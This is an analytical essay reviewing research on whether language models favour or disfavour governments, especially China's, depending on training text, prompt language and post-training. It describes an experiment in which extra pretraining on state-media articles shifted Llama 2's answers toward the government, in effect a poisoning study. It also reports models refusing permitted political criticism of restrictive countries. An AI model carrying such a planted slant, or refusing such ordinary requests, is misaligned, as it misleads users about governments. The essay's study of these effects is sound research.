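OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the researchers looked for traces of it in five of the companies' models. They selected 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were distinctive of state media and 1,000 from ordinary Chinese web text. They then gave each model the first half of a phrase and asked it to continue. According to *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website, a phrase counted as memorised if the edit distance between the model's ending and the real one was below 0.4. Edit distance here is the number of character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one ending into the other, divided by length.

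The models completed between 3% and 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary web text. A model that had not been trained on this material would rarely pass, so some of it was almost certainly in the training data, but the test cannot measure how much. Official Chinese is also formulaic, so a model that had learned the style from other documents might occasionally complete a slogan closely enough to pass.

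### Adding the articles to a model

The researchers tested whether such text changes a model's answers by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, a small model that Meta released for anyone to modify. They chose it because its training data contained little or no Chinese state media. They trained one copy on scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled outlets, and a third on general Chinese web text from CulturaX. A judge compared each copy's answers about Chinese leaders, institutions and politics with those of Llama 2 without the extra pretraining. A result of 50% would mean no difference.

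After only 6,400 scripted articles, the altered model gave the more favourable answer in nearly 80% of comparisons when the questions were in Chinese. *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* shows that all three sets of text moved the answers in the government's favour, scripted news most and general web text least. After 64,000 scripted articles, some answers had reversed. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the unaltered model answered yes, while the altered model called it a democratic country and cited the party's idea of "people's democracy".

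This is the only one of the six studies in which the researchers changed the training text themselves, so it is the best evidence that text causes the slant. It probably overstates the size of the effect in a commercial model. The researchers warn in Good Authority that models are influenced more by documents they have learned recently, and Llama 2 learned these last. It had also learned little other Chinese text to offset them. The 80% figure measures only how often an answer was more favourable, and each of those answers could have differed by a single adjective.

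Scripted news had the largest effect, followed by other state news and then general web pages. Neither recency nor Llama 2's weak Chinese explains this order, because all three copies of the model learned new Chinese text at the end of training.

The effect also appeared in languages other than that of the added articles. It was strongest in Traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with Simplified Chinese, and weaker in English than in Chinese. If commercial models were trained on similar text, their answers about the Chinese government should also be more favourable in Chinese than in English.

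State media can also sway a model's answers without being in its training data. Li and colleagues had models read retrieved articles before answering questions about territorial disputes, much as a chatbot does when it searches the web. Articles from a country's state media shifted the answers towards that country's claims. Articles written in English for foreign readers had the strongest effect. A developer who removed every state article from the training data would still have this problem if the chatbot could search the web.

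### The same question in Chinese and English

To compare commercial models, the researchers used 18 templates to generate 828 questions about six countries, their leaders and their institutions. One template asked whether a named person is a good leader, with names that included Mao Zedong and Donald Trump. They asked every question in both languages. Nine people then compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, without knowing which language each question had been asked in.

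For questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China in 75.3% of cases. For questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8%, no different from chance, so it is unlikely that GPT-3.5 simply gave more favourable answers about every government in Chinese.

Other tests used language models as judges. Osmonbekov (2026), in *'Multi-part case study on China's media' finds that AI models can't hallucinate*, reports that the Chinese answer was more favourable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Waight and colleagues also report that the pattern grew stronger with model size, so more capable models did not correct for the source of their text.

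Researchers' questions can be blunter than those of ordinary users, so the fifth study also used 822 political questions that people had typed to ChatGPT in Chinese, with English translations by GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet's answer to the Chinese version was more favourable to China's government than its answer to the English version nearly 75% of the time, and GPT-4o's was about 68% of the time. Compared with the results on the researchers' own questions, the difference was smaller for GPT-4o and slightly larger for Claude Sonnet, so there is no sign that the researchers' questions consistently inflated the result.

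### From China to 37 countries

China could be a special case, since few governments publish so much or control their press so closely. The sixth study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of one language's speakers. This rule keeps languages such as Vietnamese and Turkmen but excludes Spanish and Arabic, because no single government controls most of what people write in those two. The researchers asked about each country's leaders and institutions in English and in the national language, then compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index.

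The less free a country's press, the more models tended to favour its government when answering in the national language rather than in English. *State Media Influences LLM Responses*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Sonnet's answer was more favourable in the national language 75% of the time for countries in the press freedom index's worst category, "very serious", and 54% of the time for countries rated "good".

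The models in the *Nature* article were old by the time it appeared, so the researchers repeated the work on models current in spring 2026, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and the favourability of national-language answers relative to English ones was −0.89. The 38th country is apparently China, which *Cross-National Audit* adds as a reference point. A straight-line fit to the press freedom scores would therefore account for about 79% of the variation between countries. That is unusually close for political data, though averaging over many questions and several judges improves the fit by reducing noise.

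Every newer model was also still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The newer models completed state media phrases at much higher rates than the older ones, but some of the difference may come from a change in method. The researchers told the newer models to continue the text without commenting on it, and reused the older models' original answers.

Even a strong correlation across countries does not identify the cause. Countries with little press freedom may also have poorer schools, fewer websites or languages that models handle badly. Waight and colleagues describe the result as correlational and rely on the Chinese case study for the mechanism. That is reasonable, but the mechanism has been shown in detail only for China, whose press is among the most tightly managed in the world.

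### What a gap between languages measures

The audit measures how much more or less favourably a model describes a country when the language of the question changes. It does not rank countries. For example, a model's answers about a censored state might score 20 out of 100 for favourability in English and 40 in the national language, while its answers about an open society score 75 and 72. The audit would find a large gap for the censored state, even though the open society scores higher in both languages. If the censored state scored 75 and 95 instead, the gap would be just as large, but the censored state would tie with the open society in English and score higher in the national language.

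The gap between a model's Chinese and English answers can be misleading as a measure of its bias. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was more favourable about China in Chinese than in English in only 59% of comparisons. *Model Audit* attributes this small gap to English answers that were already strongly favourable, including one that called the Chinese legal system "fundamentally fair and just".

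To compare models with each other, the researchers needed a different method, which *Cross-Model Audit* sets out. They treated each of nine models in each of two languages as a player in a tournament, which makes 18 players, and had judges pick the more favourable answer in pairs. The Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians also use to rate sports teams, then gave every player a strength s:

P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

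DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages. Its odds of beating an average opponent were about 40 to 1, which means it would win about 40 of every 41 comparisons. The tournament ranks models only on how they treat China, so it also doesn't show whether any of them treats China better than, say, Norway.

Comparing languages has a large advantage because the model and the country stay the same, so the government's real conduct cannot explain a difference in the answers. The comparison needs no independent count of abuses, but without one it cannot show which answer is nearer the truth.

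The gap between Chinese and English answers may also understate the total effect of state media. In the Llama 2 experiment, Chinese articles changed the answers in other languages. If that happens in commercial models, state text has made their English answers more favourable too, and the gap leaves out the slant that both languages share. Someone who asks only in English would still get that slant and have no second answer to compare it with.

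### The freest countries

The 37-country audit also offers slight evidence that training on an open country's own press makes a model's answers about that country less favourable. For countries with a free press, Waight and colleagues found little difference between answers in different languages, and in some cases the national-language answers were slightly less favourable than the English ones.

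A plausible explanation is that a small democracy's newspapers are full of complaints about ministers, hospitals and the police, while the English text about it comes from foreigners who rarely follow such things. The model's training data would then cover the country's faults more fully in the national language than in English. This is what the argument predicts, and the finding is more interesting because the study was designed to investigate something else.

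This evidence is thin, though. The negative differences were slight, and Claude Sonnet's average of 54% for the freest group points the other way. A favourable answer in English could also come from excessive praise by foreign admirers, in which case the national-language answer would be fair. The audit also cannot include the United States or Britain, because it compares every other language with English. The only cross-national test that bears on the question therefore leaves out the country about which Amnesty International issued the most press releases.

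### English as the yardstick

Using English answers for comparison is a problem for the censored countries too. Much of the English text about Turkmenistan, for example, probably concerns repression. The audit would find a gap if the Turkmen answers were too kind, if the English ones were too harsh, or both. The correlation with press freedom could in principle arise even if the answers in every national language were fair, as long as English text was unfairly harsh on countries with less press freedom, and harshest on those with the least.

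Cole's finding that American newspapers concentrated their human rights coverage on the most repressive countries gives reason to worry that English text is slanted against those countries, although harsh coverage of a repressive government may be accurate. The Llama 2 experiment avoids this problem because it compared models that answered in the same language. For the other countries, adding a third language to the comparison would help. If answers about Vietnam were kinder in Vietnamese than in English, Portuguese and Japanese, the slant would more likely be in the Vietnamese text.

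Some researchers have found that the language of the prompt makes little difference to how models treat countries. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025), four models chose between pairs of countries, and switching from English to French, Russian or Simplified Chinese seldom changed their position. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) used models to score how countries had developed through history, and the scores barely moved when the researchers translated the prompts for five countries. This may be because the models often kept reasoning in English regardless of the prompt's language.

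These results are compatible with those in *Nature*, because a judge who reads two answers side by side can notice a warmer tone that is too slight to change a score or make a model switch sides. They suggest that language may matter less when a user asks for a numerical rating than when they ask an open question. But language can change which side a model takes in a direct dispute between two countries. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) examined seven disputes between speakers of different languages and found that models reversed their stance in 36.7% of cases. GPT-4o-mini backed Greece on the Aegean islands when asked in Greek and Turkey when asked in Turkish.

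### Other differences between languages

The Greek answer shows that writing in a language can favour its speakers' country even without censorship, because people everywhere write more from their own side. This could account for part of the Chinese result, but it fits the 37-country result less well, because patriotic writing should produce a gap in free countries too. The gap there is small, which suggests that national pride alone has little effect, unless people in less free countries also post much more patriotically.

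Population matters as well. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Western models did worse on questions about Taiwan's sovereignty when asked in Chinese than in English. The paper attributes this to censorship, but also notes that mainland China has about 60 times as many people as Taiwan. With that ratio, mainland views would dominate Chinese text even if neither government interfered with writers.

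Models' answers can change considerably with language for reasons nobody has identified. A broader study, *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026), had 11 models write for, against and neutrally about 14 topics in 16 languages. For each model, language and topic, it measured where the neutral passages fell between the model's own arguments for and against. Language and its interactions with other factors accounted for 62% of the systematic variation, and the choice of model for 12%. Of the 14 topics, language mattered most on democracy.

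No language leaned the same way on every topic, and the pattern matched known cultural differences no better than chance. This makes GPT-3.5's neutral answers about other countries less reassuring, because if language effects vary by topic, Chinese could shift answers about China for some unrelated reason without shifting answers about France. Amayuelas and colleagues also found that 88% of the variation came from the wording of the prompt within a single language and topic. A gap between two languages is therefore convincing only when it holds over many questions, as it did in the 828-question audit, and preferably over many countries.

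### Models judging models

People checked the answers of only one model, and only for Chinese and English. Language models judged the rest. In the *Nature* article, GPT-4o judged OpenAI's models, itself included, and Claude Opus judged Anthropic's. A judge trained on the same text as the model it judges might not detect a slant that they share.

Such judges may be unreliable. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave five models the same correct answers in up to 20 languages per task and asked them to grade each one. The grades should have been the same in every language, but agreement between languages averaged only about 0.3 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was lowest for languages with little text online. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews a study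 in which models agreed with people more when choosing the better of two answers (0.49) than when scoring one answer at a time (0.31).

Waight and colleagues asked judges to choose between two answers, which is the more reliable of these methods. The judges saw each pair translated into one language and then into the other, in random order. The 2026 repeat used a panel of six judges from five companies for most models. Where people and a model both judged GPT-3.5's answers about China, the totals were close, at 75.3% and 72.6%.

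Careless judging would also tend to hide a gap rather than create one. Let p be the true share of pairs in which the national-language answer is more favourable, and q the chance that the judge gets a pair right:

observed share = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If the true share is 80% and the judge is right three times in four, the observed share is 65%. Judges are probably worst at languages such as Turkmen, so random mistakes would shrink the gap in some of the least free countries and weaken the correlation. Only a consistent mistake could produce the result, such as translation making official phrases sound warmer than they are. Speakers of a dozen or so of the 37 languages could settle whether this happened by rating a sample of answers.

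Researchers also have to decide how to treat refusals. The original audits passed them to the judge like any other answer. In the repeat, the researchers dropped every question that a model refused in either language, which removed 2.5% of the cross-national questions for GPT-5.5 and 33.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The dropped questions may have been the ones on which language mattered most.

Excluding refusals from the analysis also hides another way a censored state can be treated more gently. Osmonbekov describes tests by Meta's independent Oversight Board, in which ten models refused 34% of requests to write political criticism about five countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of requests about five freer countries. Some refusals cited the restrictive countries' laws, although the testers were in Australia. Two of the ten models refused nothing, so developers can evidently avoid these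 refusals.

### Missing criticism or added praise

Good Authority describes how a government that forbids local media to criticise it makes the training text less critical, which is a form of documentation asymmetry. But the case study on China mostly traces articles that the government adds to the text. Researchers cannot separate these causes by looking only at a model's final answers, because both make the training text more favourable to the government.

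Suppose 1,000 pages in a language discuss a country's government, and 300 of them are critical. If the government publishes 500 more approved pages, the critical share falls from 30% to 20%. If its censors instead delete 125 critical pages, the share also falls to 20%. A model that follows the tone of its training text would answer similarly in either case, but a developer could undo only the first change, by filtering out the added pages.

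Training Llama 2 on general Chinese web text also made its answers more favourable to the government, even though fewer than 2% of the documents in that corpus matched state media. Ordinary Chinese pages may contain little criticism of the government because people could not safely publish it. Alternatively, the small share of state text may have been enough to shift the answers, or Llama 2 may have changed simply because it was learning more Chinese.

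An experiment could separate the effect of missing criticism from the effect of added propaganda, using a newspaper archive from a free country. Researchers would train one copy of a model on the whole archive, a second on the archive with most of its articles about official misconduct replaced by neutral articles of equal length, and a third on the whole archive plus invented government press releases. If the second copy's answers about the government were more favourable than the first's, missing criticism would be enough to cause the slant without any propaganda.

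## Whether models judge open or censored countries more harshly

Researchers need an outside judgement of each country to tell whether a model is too hard on Norway or too easy on Turkmenistan, because comparing its answers in two languages cannot show this. In *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom*, Loaiza, Vestrelli and colleagues (2025) used the World Press Freedom Index, and suggested unequal documentation as one cause of the errors they found. Their study is the most direct test so far of whether models judge open or censored countries more harshly.

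### Six models and 180 countries

Reporters Without Borders bases most of its press freedom index on a questionnaire that journalists, researchers and human rights defenders fill in about each country. In early 2025, Loaiza and colleagues put the questionnaire's 117 questions to six models, naming one of 180 countries each time, such as whether the broadcast licensing process is transparent in Cameroon. The models had to pick from a list of answers, which were scored as in the index, from 0 for the worst to 100 for the best, with any others evenly spaced between them.

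All six models rated press freedom lower than the experts did in most countries. DeepSeek did so in 71% of them, Mistral in 87%, Falcon in 89%, Qwen in 93%, Gemini in 96% and ChatGPT in 97%. The paper's abstract gives the highest share as 93%, which contradicts its figures for the two American models, Gemini and ChatGPT. DeepSeek's scores averaged 5.6 points below the experts' and ChatGPT's averaged 16.8 points below.

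Uniform harshness would not support the argument, because it leaves the gap between open and censored countries unchanged. But the models underrated freer countries by more. Loaiza and colleagues fitted a straight line to the errors:

model score − expert score = a + b × expert score

With all six models pooled, b was −0.251. For two countries that the experts score at 90 and 30, the line predicts model scores about 45 points apart instead of 60. The freer country would still come out well ahead, but its lead would be about 15 points too small, which is the modest form of the argument's conclusion.

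The models seldom rated censored countries higher than the experts did. They underrated most censored countries, but by less than free ones. DeepSeek's fitted line shows it overrating only countries that the experts scored below about 25, and ChatGPT underrated countries across the whole scale. Falcon, a model from the United Arab Emirates, was the most extreme case, with a b of −0.674 that would shrink a 60-point gap to about 20.

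### Figures that disagree

The table of results for individual models wrongly shows the errors as depending on the models' own scores, whereas in the paper's equation and discussion they depend on the experts' scores. The 15-point calculation works only if the equation is right.

The published numbers imply that each fitted line must relate a model's error to the expert score rather than to the model's own score. A fitted line of this kind always passes through the averages of both variables, so putting a model's average error into its line gives the average of the other variable. That average is 56 or 57 for all six models. The experts' average should be the same whichever model is under test, while the models' own averages would differ by about 11 points.

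The size of the slope is less certain. The six separate slopes average −0.34, although pooling nearly the same countries should give a slope close to that average. Another set of slopes, for open-ended answers, averages −0.23. Depending on which figures are right, the 60-point gap shrinks by 14 to 21 points.

Five of the six models also showed home bias, meaning that they rated their developer's country better than their other ratings would predict. According to the paper's text, this bias was 11.5 points for DeepSeek and 9.2 for Qwen, both Chinese models. It was 9.5 for Gemini, 8.1 for ChatGPT and only 1.9 for Falcon. Mistral, a French model, is presented as the exception, but its home bias is +2.3 in the text and −2.9 in an appendix table.

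Different baselines may explain the change of sign. Mistral underrated countries by 11.9 points on average and, according to the appendix, France by about 14.8, which is more than average. But its fitted line predicts that it would underrate a country scoring 75 by about 18 points, so it underrated France less than would be expected from its ratings of other free countries. The same explanation fits Falcon, whose home bias rises from 1.9 in the text to 18.0 in the appendix. It does not fit DeepSeek, whose home bias is 11.5 in the text and 26.5 in the appendix, so the direction of DeepSeek's bias is clear but its size is uncertain.

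Because of home bias, a comparison between two countries depends partly on who built the model. DeepSeek rated China nearly 20 points above the index, which narrows the gap between China and the United States. The American models rated the United States more leniently than similarly free countries, which widens the gap.

### Cautious answers and mistaken experts

Scale compression, a tendency to avoid the ends of a scale, would produce the same slope even if every country's record were complete. The question about Cameroon has five possible answers, and the middle one, "no opinion", scores 50. Suppose a model gives a 50-point answer to a random quarter of the questions and agrees with the experts on the rest:

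model score = 0.75 × expert score + 0.25 × 50

A country that the experts score at 90 then gets 80, and one they score at 30 gets 35. The gap falls from 60 points to 45, as in the pooled result. Compression alone would not explain why the models underrated nearly every country, but a model can both pull scores toward the middle and score countries too low overall.

This explanation has some support. When the researchers repeated the survey for 22 countries with the answers in random order, the slope became steeper for all six models. Shuffling would have this effect if it made the models answer more haphazardly, because random answers average near 50. The smaller set of countries could also have caused the change.

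Errors in the index would tilt the line too. Suppose a model judges every country perfectly, while the experts' scores are sometimes too high and sometimes too low by chance. Countries with lucky scores will be over-represented near the top, where the perfect model will seem to underrate them. Near the bottom it will seem to overrate countries with unlucky scores. In this case:

b = −(variance of the experts' errors) / (variance of the experts' scores)

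Random error alone would have to make up a quarter of the variance in the experts' scores to produce the whole slope. That is a lot for an established index, but the study used scores for separate categories such as law and safety, which are probably noisier than the overall score. Moderate error combined with some compression would also produce the whole slope.

The six models' agreement does not rule out either explanation. All six were tested with the same questionnaire and index, and *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* warns that models trained on overlapping text can agree because they share a bias.

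### A control on life expectancy

Researchers could test for compression by asking about something that does not depend on reports of wrongdoing, such as life expectancy. Each model would rate a country's life expectancy as very high, high, average, low or very low, with fixed limits for each answer, and researchers would convert the answers to the same 0 to 100 scale. If the line for life expectancy also had a slope of about −0.25, compression would be enough to explain the result for press freedom. A slope near zero would show that the models can use the whole scale, making compression a less likely cause.

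Life expectancy is an imperfect control because some countries register deaths poorly, so their official figures are estimates, and because a model may reproduce a memorised figure without making a judgement. Questions that require judgement but have little to do with government, such as how much mountains hinder road building, would be useful additional controls. Models also tend to have less information about countries outside the West, which could make their answers about those countries more middling. A fair comparison would therefore use the same countries for the government questions and the controls.

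A second expert survey of press freedom would prevent errors in the index from creating a false slope, as long as the two sets of experts made independent mistakes. Researchers would calculate each model's error from one survey and arrange the countries by the other.

Even if the slope survived these checks, something other than unequal records could have caused it. Loaiza and colleagues propose unequal records as a hypothesis and did not measure how much text about press freedom violations each country had. If this explanation is right, models should judge a free country with an unusually large record, such as the United States, especially harshly. In the 22-country check, the Western models and Qwen rated the United States better than expected, and the ratings from DeepSeek and Falcon did not differ significantly from what was expected. Home bias may have hidden an effect in the American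 models, but it cannot have hidden one in the Chinese models.

### Ratings of democracy

A similar audit of democracy ratings found a different pattern. In the Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) research project, about six experts grade each aspect of a country's politics, such as whether the media are biased against the opposition. Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, gave two models V-Dem's questions on 54 such aspects of 171 countries for 2023. The models could not have memorised the experts' grades, which came out after their training data ended.

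OpenAI's GPT-4o graded about 80% of countries lower than the experts did, while Meta's Llama 3.1 70B graded 97% of them higher. Both models matched the experts almost perfectly on countries where the experts agreed with one another, which were mostly rich democracies such as Denmark and Switzerland. The models erred mainly on poorer and less democratic countries, which GPT-4o graded too low and Llama too high.

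GPT-4o's errors contradict the press freedom result. It rated Denmark accurately and less democratic countries too harshly, whereas Denmark should have been underrated if large records of domestic criticism lowered a country's ratings. Llama's errors fit the argument, since it narrowed the gap by overrating the less democratic countries. However, Denmark's grades were close to the maximum, so Llama could hardly overrate it. A model with the same tendency to overrate every country would have shown much the same pattern.

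Averaging the two models' grades brought them, on average, within about 0.1 of a grade of the experts', in both easy and difficult countries. This worked because the two models happened to err in opposite directions. If both had graded censored states too leniently, their average would have been too lenient as well.

*JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe, 2026) repeated the exercise in autumn 2026 with newer models. Grades from GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, had an average correlation of 0.63 with the experts' grades, no higher than GPT-4o's. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B reached 0.59. The newer models' training data may have included the experts' grades, which makes the lack of improvement more surprising.

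A correlation cannot show whether a model is too harsh or too kind, because lowering every grade by the same amount leaves the correlation unchanged. The results do show that every model did worse on grades that had changed since the previous year. Models may be relying on a country's older reputation, in which case their grades would lag when a free country becomes more repressive or a repressive one opens up.

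### Corruption and past atrocities

Corruption would be a good subject for such an audit, since investigative reporters can make a fairly honest government look crooked, but there seems to be no comparable audit of it. The usual yardstick, Transparency International's index, would be a poor one. *Validating corruption risk measures* (2023) notes that the index measures perceived corruption, which media coverage of scandals can influence. If a free press makes both the index and the models too harsh on the same country, the models will look accurate. Surveys asking people whether they have paid a bribe would be better, although people in a censored state may be afraid to answer.

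For past atrocities and other contested events, researchers can check a model's account against what historians have established. Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, collected 500 events from 45 countries and regions. For each event, they wrote one summary of the facts and one of the distorted version that a government or movement had promoted. They asked five models about the events in 11 ways, such as a plain question or a request for a museum label. Three other models judged whether each answer was closer to the facts or to the distorted version.

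With neutral requests, between 10.6% (Grok-3-mini) and 31.6% (Mistral 7B) of answers were not closer to the facts than to the distorted version. When the request called for the distorted version, the range was 81% to 97%. One answer shows how a model can hide a state's wrongdoing without repeating its propaganda. The model was asked for a museum label about a serious Soviet industrial accident of 1957. That year a tank of nuclear waste exploded at Kyshtym, in the Urals, and Soviet officials concealed it. The model instead produced a label about a fictitious dam burst, naming a river and a date.

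These rates cannot show whether models judge open or censored countries more leniently. Seven countries supply 84% of the events, and the researchers deliberately favoured controversial governments when selecting them. Every event also needed a reliable factual account, so the collection leaves out successful cover-ups, which models would probably know least about.

### Votes at the United Nations

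Other audits have found models to be harsher on censored states, at least when those states are China and Russia. *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (Choi, Choi and Jang, 2026) tested four fairly small models on the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. In one test, the models chose which of two countries was more "irresponsible" or "uncooperative". In another, they ranked all five by their contribution to matters such as human rights, or by how badly they behaved.

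The baseline for these two tests came from the countries' votes on failed draft resolutions. A vote in favour added to a country's score, a vote against subtracted twice as much, and an abstention added nothing, with adjustments for the subject and for who had proposed the draft. All four models ranked China worse than the baseline did in most categories. In the ranking test, three models did so on all seven topics and the fourth on six. The models nearly always ranked the United States better than the baseline did.

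The baseline makes this weak evidence of bias. It ranks China first on human rights and the United States last because it counts how governments voted at the United Nations and ignores what their police did at home. A model that took the detention camps in Xinjiang into account would rank China lower and so look biased against it. A country in first place can also only move down, so a model that ranked the five countries at random would place China below first four times in five. Three of the models were harsher on China than chance alone would predict, but some of the apparent bias came from the test itself.

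A third test compared the models' votes with the countries' real votes. Each model voted on 66 failed drafts as the representative of each country. When voting as China, GPT-4o-mini was far more hostile to the drafts than China had been, while the other three models were slightly more supportive than China had been. When voting as the United States, Britain and France, all four models were much more supportive than those countries had been.

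The Security Council publishes every member's vote, so the reporting rate is effectively 100% for all five countries, and unequal records of the votes cannot have caused these errors. The models may have relied on general reputation, which favoured the three open societies, and expected Western countries to support resolutions even when they had not. The researchers found no such split among ten elected members of the council, including Japan, Gabon and the United Arab Emirates, so the pattern may be specific to the major powers.

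### The same policy with a different supporter

*Geopolitical alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) avoided the need for a baseline by changing only the named supporter of a policy. Four models rated two mild policies, a shared digital customs platform and a shared system for reporting cyberattacks, from 0 to 100. Each description ended with a statement that the United States, the European Union, China or Russia supported the policy. The ratings were averaged over both policies.

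| Model | United States | European Union | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.5 | 78.6 | 66.6 | 63.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 54.5 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0 | 83.0 | 49.9 | 36.2 |
| DeepSeek | 85.2 | 83.5 | 84.8 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek, asked to explain its rating | 74.8 | 74.5 | 61.5 | 47.8 |

The three American models rated a policy lower when China or Russia supported it. DeepSeek did so only when the request asked for a short explanation along with the number. Its rating then fell by 23 points when China supported the policy and by 33 when Russia did. The same request made Gemini less severe on both countries. An audit that asks only for numbers can therefore miss or exaggerate a preference that appears in ordinary conversation.

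Some of the distrust may be reasonable. Claude scored the customs platform only 8 points lower with Chinese support than with American support, and 1 point lower with Russian support. Its penalties were much larger for the cyberattack system, where a hostile member could exploit what the others shared. When China was the supporter, models mentioned surveillance and data security in their explanations. The experiment does not show how large a fair penalty would be, and each average comes from only 20 answers.

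### Swapping the attacker and the victim

Models can also favour a country when they apply the law. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) wrote 61 templates for imaginary violations of international law, such as war crimes. They presented each scenario twice, once with country A attacking country B and once with the roles reversed. Seven models classified the act, rated its severity and argued for each side. Claude Opus 4.5 then read each pair of answers and judged which country the model had treated better.

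Where the judge saw a difference, the models favoured South Korea over North Korea in 89% of cases, Ukraine over Russia in 86%, and the United States over China in 76%. These results are evidence against the idea that an open society's longer record of wrongdoing makes models treat it more harshly.

The judge's own views may have inflated the differences. When the researchers repeated part of the test with the countries' names hidden from the judge, the share of cases favouring the United States over China dropped from 79% to 54%. South Korea's share fell from 84% to 65%, and Ukraine's from 82% to 72%. Hiding the names may also have removed information that the judge needed. Models even favoured one invented country, Aurelia, over another, Ferrum, in 76% of cases, perhaps because the name Aurelia suggests gold and Ferrum suggests iron.

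Openness does not explain all of the preferences. Models favoured Saudi Arabia over Iran in 67% of cases, although both governments censor the press heavily, and they treated China and Taiwan almost equally. Ties with the West would explain the preference for Saudi Arabia better than press freedom does, but they would not explain the nearly equal treatment of China and Taiwan.

### Facts and attitudes

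The audits' results seem to differ partly because they measure different things. The simulated votes and the accounts of past events concern facts researchers can check. The ratings of press freedom and democracy concern expert judgements, which are the best available substitute for facts but contain errors. The choice of an "irresponsible" country, the ratings of policies with different supporters and the swapped legal scenarios mostly measure attitudes.

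A model can underrate a country and still favour it over others. For example, it might score Norway's press 20 points too low and still rate Norway as far more trustworthy than Eritrea. The attitude studies therefore contradict the claim that models judge open societies more harshly than censored ones. Models may still make the gap between them too small, which the studies do not rule out because nobody has established how large the gap in trust should be.

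The evidence for the modest claim is weak. The press freedom audit is consistent with it, but scale compression and errors in the index could account for much of the slope. On democracy, one model's errors fit the claim, but the other's contradict it. For the major powers, the evidence that models favour Western countries over China and Russia is stronger than the evidence that they are especially harsh towards open societies.

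That preference might come from the two governments' repression, their rivalry with the West, or both. Most of these tests cannot separate the two causes, and they also used English. Waight and colleagues found that models gave more favorable answers about the governments of censored countries when asked in those countries' languages, so someone asking in Russian might get answers less critical of the Russian government.

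## Whether training text or developers' choices cause the pattern

Under the argument's third premise, the pattern comes from how models treat their training text. But developers could also introduce a slant towards or against a country in post-training. If that is the main cause, unequal records matter much less than the argument implies.

Researchers can separate the effects of training text from those of developers' choices by testing the same model before and after post-training. Bladon and Bent (2026) did this for seven models in *It's the Humans, Not the Data* and concluded that the slant comes from post-training.

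### Seven models before and after post-training

Each of the seven pairs was a base model and the chat model its developer made from it. Three of the developers are Western (Mistral, Meta and Google) and four are Chinese (Alibaba, Baichuan, Zhipu and 01.AI). Bladon and Bent wrote 79 short scenarios about clashes between two countries and filled in the names of eight real countries, which make 28 pairs of countries. In one, a military aircraft from one country enters another's airspace. The second country shoots it down, killing the crew, and the governments disagree about whether the intrusion was a mistake.

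The models had to choose which country had acted more justifiably and, separately, which had acted less justifiably. Bladon and Bent read the probability that a model gave to each answer and expressed its preference as log-odds:

log-odds = ln(P(China) / P(other country))

A score of zero is neutral, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour, and +3 means about 20 to 1. The researchers swapped the order of the countries to cancel any preference for whichever was named first. The main results use only the 31 scenarios in which a model that favoured a country on one question usually favoured it on the other too. A looser rule kept 75 scenarios and did not change the direction of the results.

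In English, six of the seven base models scored between −0.73 and −0.15, which Bladon and Bent call near neutral. Post-training moved Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 from −0.15 to +2.91, which is odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. It moved all three Western models against China, by between 0.72 and 2.04. It moved the Baichuan and Zhipu models towards China, by 0.42 and 1.36, and 01.AI's model slightly against China.

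Qwen's base model is the most convincing case. Alibaba had pretrained it mainly on Chinese text, and it answered the questions in the required form, yet it did not side with China. A large amount of Chinese text was therefore not enough to produce an open preference for China on this test.

The evidence from the other models is weaker. Only Qwen ended up clearly on China's side, and Baichuan's final score of +0.17 could be chance. Bladon and Bent count six of the seven developers as shifting their models towards their own side, but a split at least that uneven would happen one time in eight if each model were equally likely to shift either way. They also count a Western model's move against China as a shift towards the West. Mistral's chat model, which is French, disfavoured France when asked in English and favoured it only when asked in French.

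The results for two of the base models are also hard to interpret. Zhipu's was the only one that wasn't close to neutral, scoring −1.47, and it may already have been trained on the kind of material that developers use in post-training. Mistral's gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of only 0.04%, so its score is weak evidence of what it would normally write. All seven models were small enough to run on one graphics card, and larger commercial models may behave differently.

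The size of the slant also depended on how the models had to answer. When Qwen could explain its reasoning before choosing, its preference for China fell from +2.91 to +0.84. Its actual choices were almost evenly split, because it tended to pick whichever country appeared second. Google's Gemma showed a stronger slant against China when it could explain its reasoning, moving from −1.01 to −4.65.

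The scenarios also supply all the facts, so they measure whether a model favours one side, not what it has learned about a country's record. A model could greatly underestimate how many prisoners a government tortures and still be neutral in a scenario about a downed aircraft. The scenarios leave out Taiwan, Tiananmen and Xinjiang, the most heavily censored topics. Bladon and Bent therefore provide good evidence that post-training can make a model favour one side, but only indirect evidence about the effect of unequal documentation.

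### How added text can still matter

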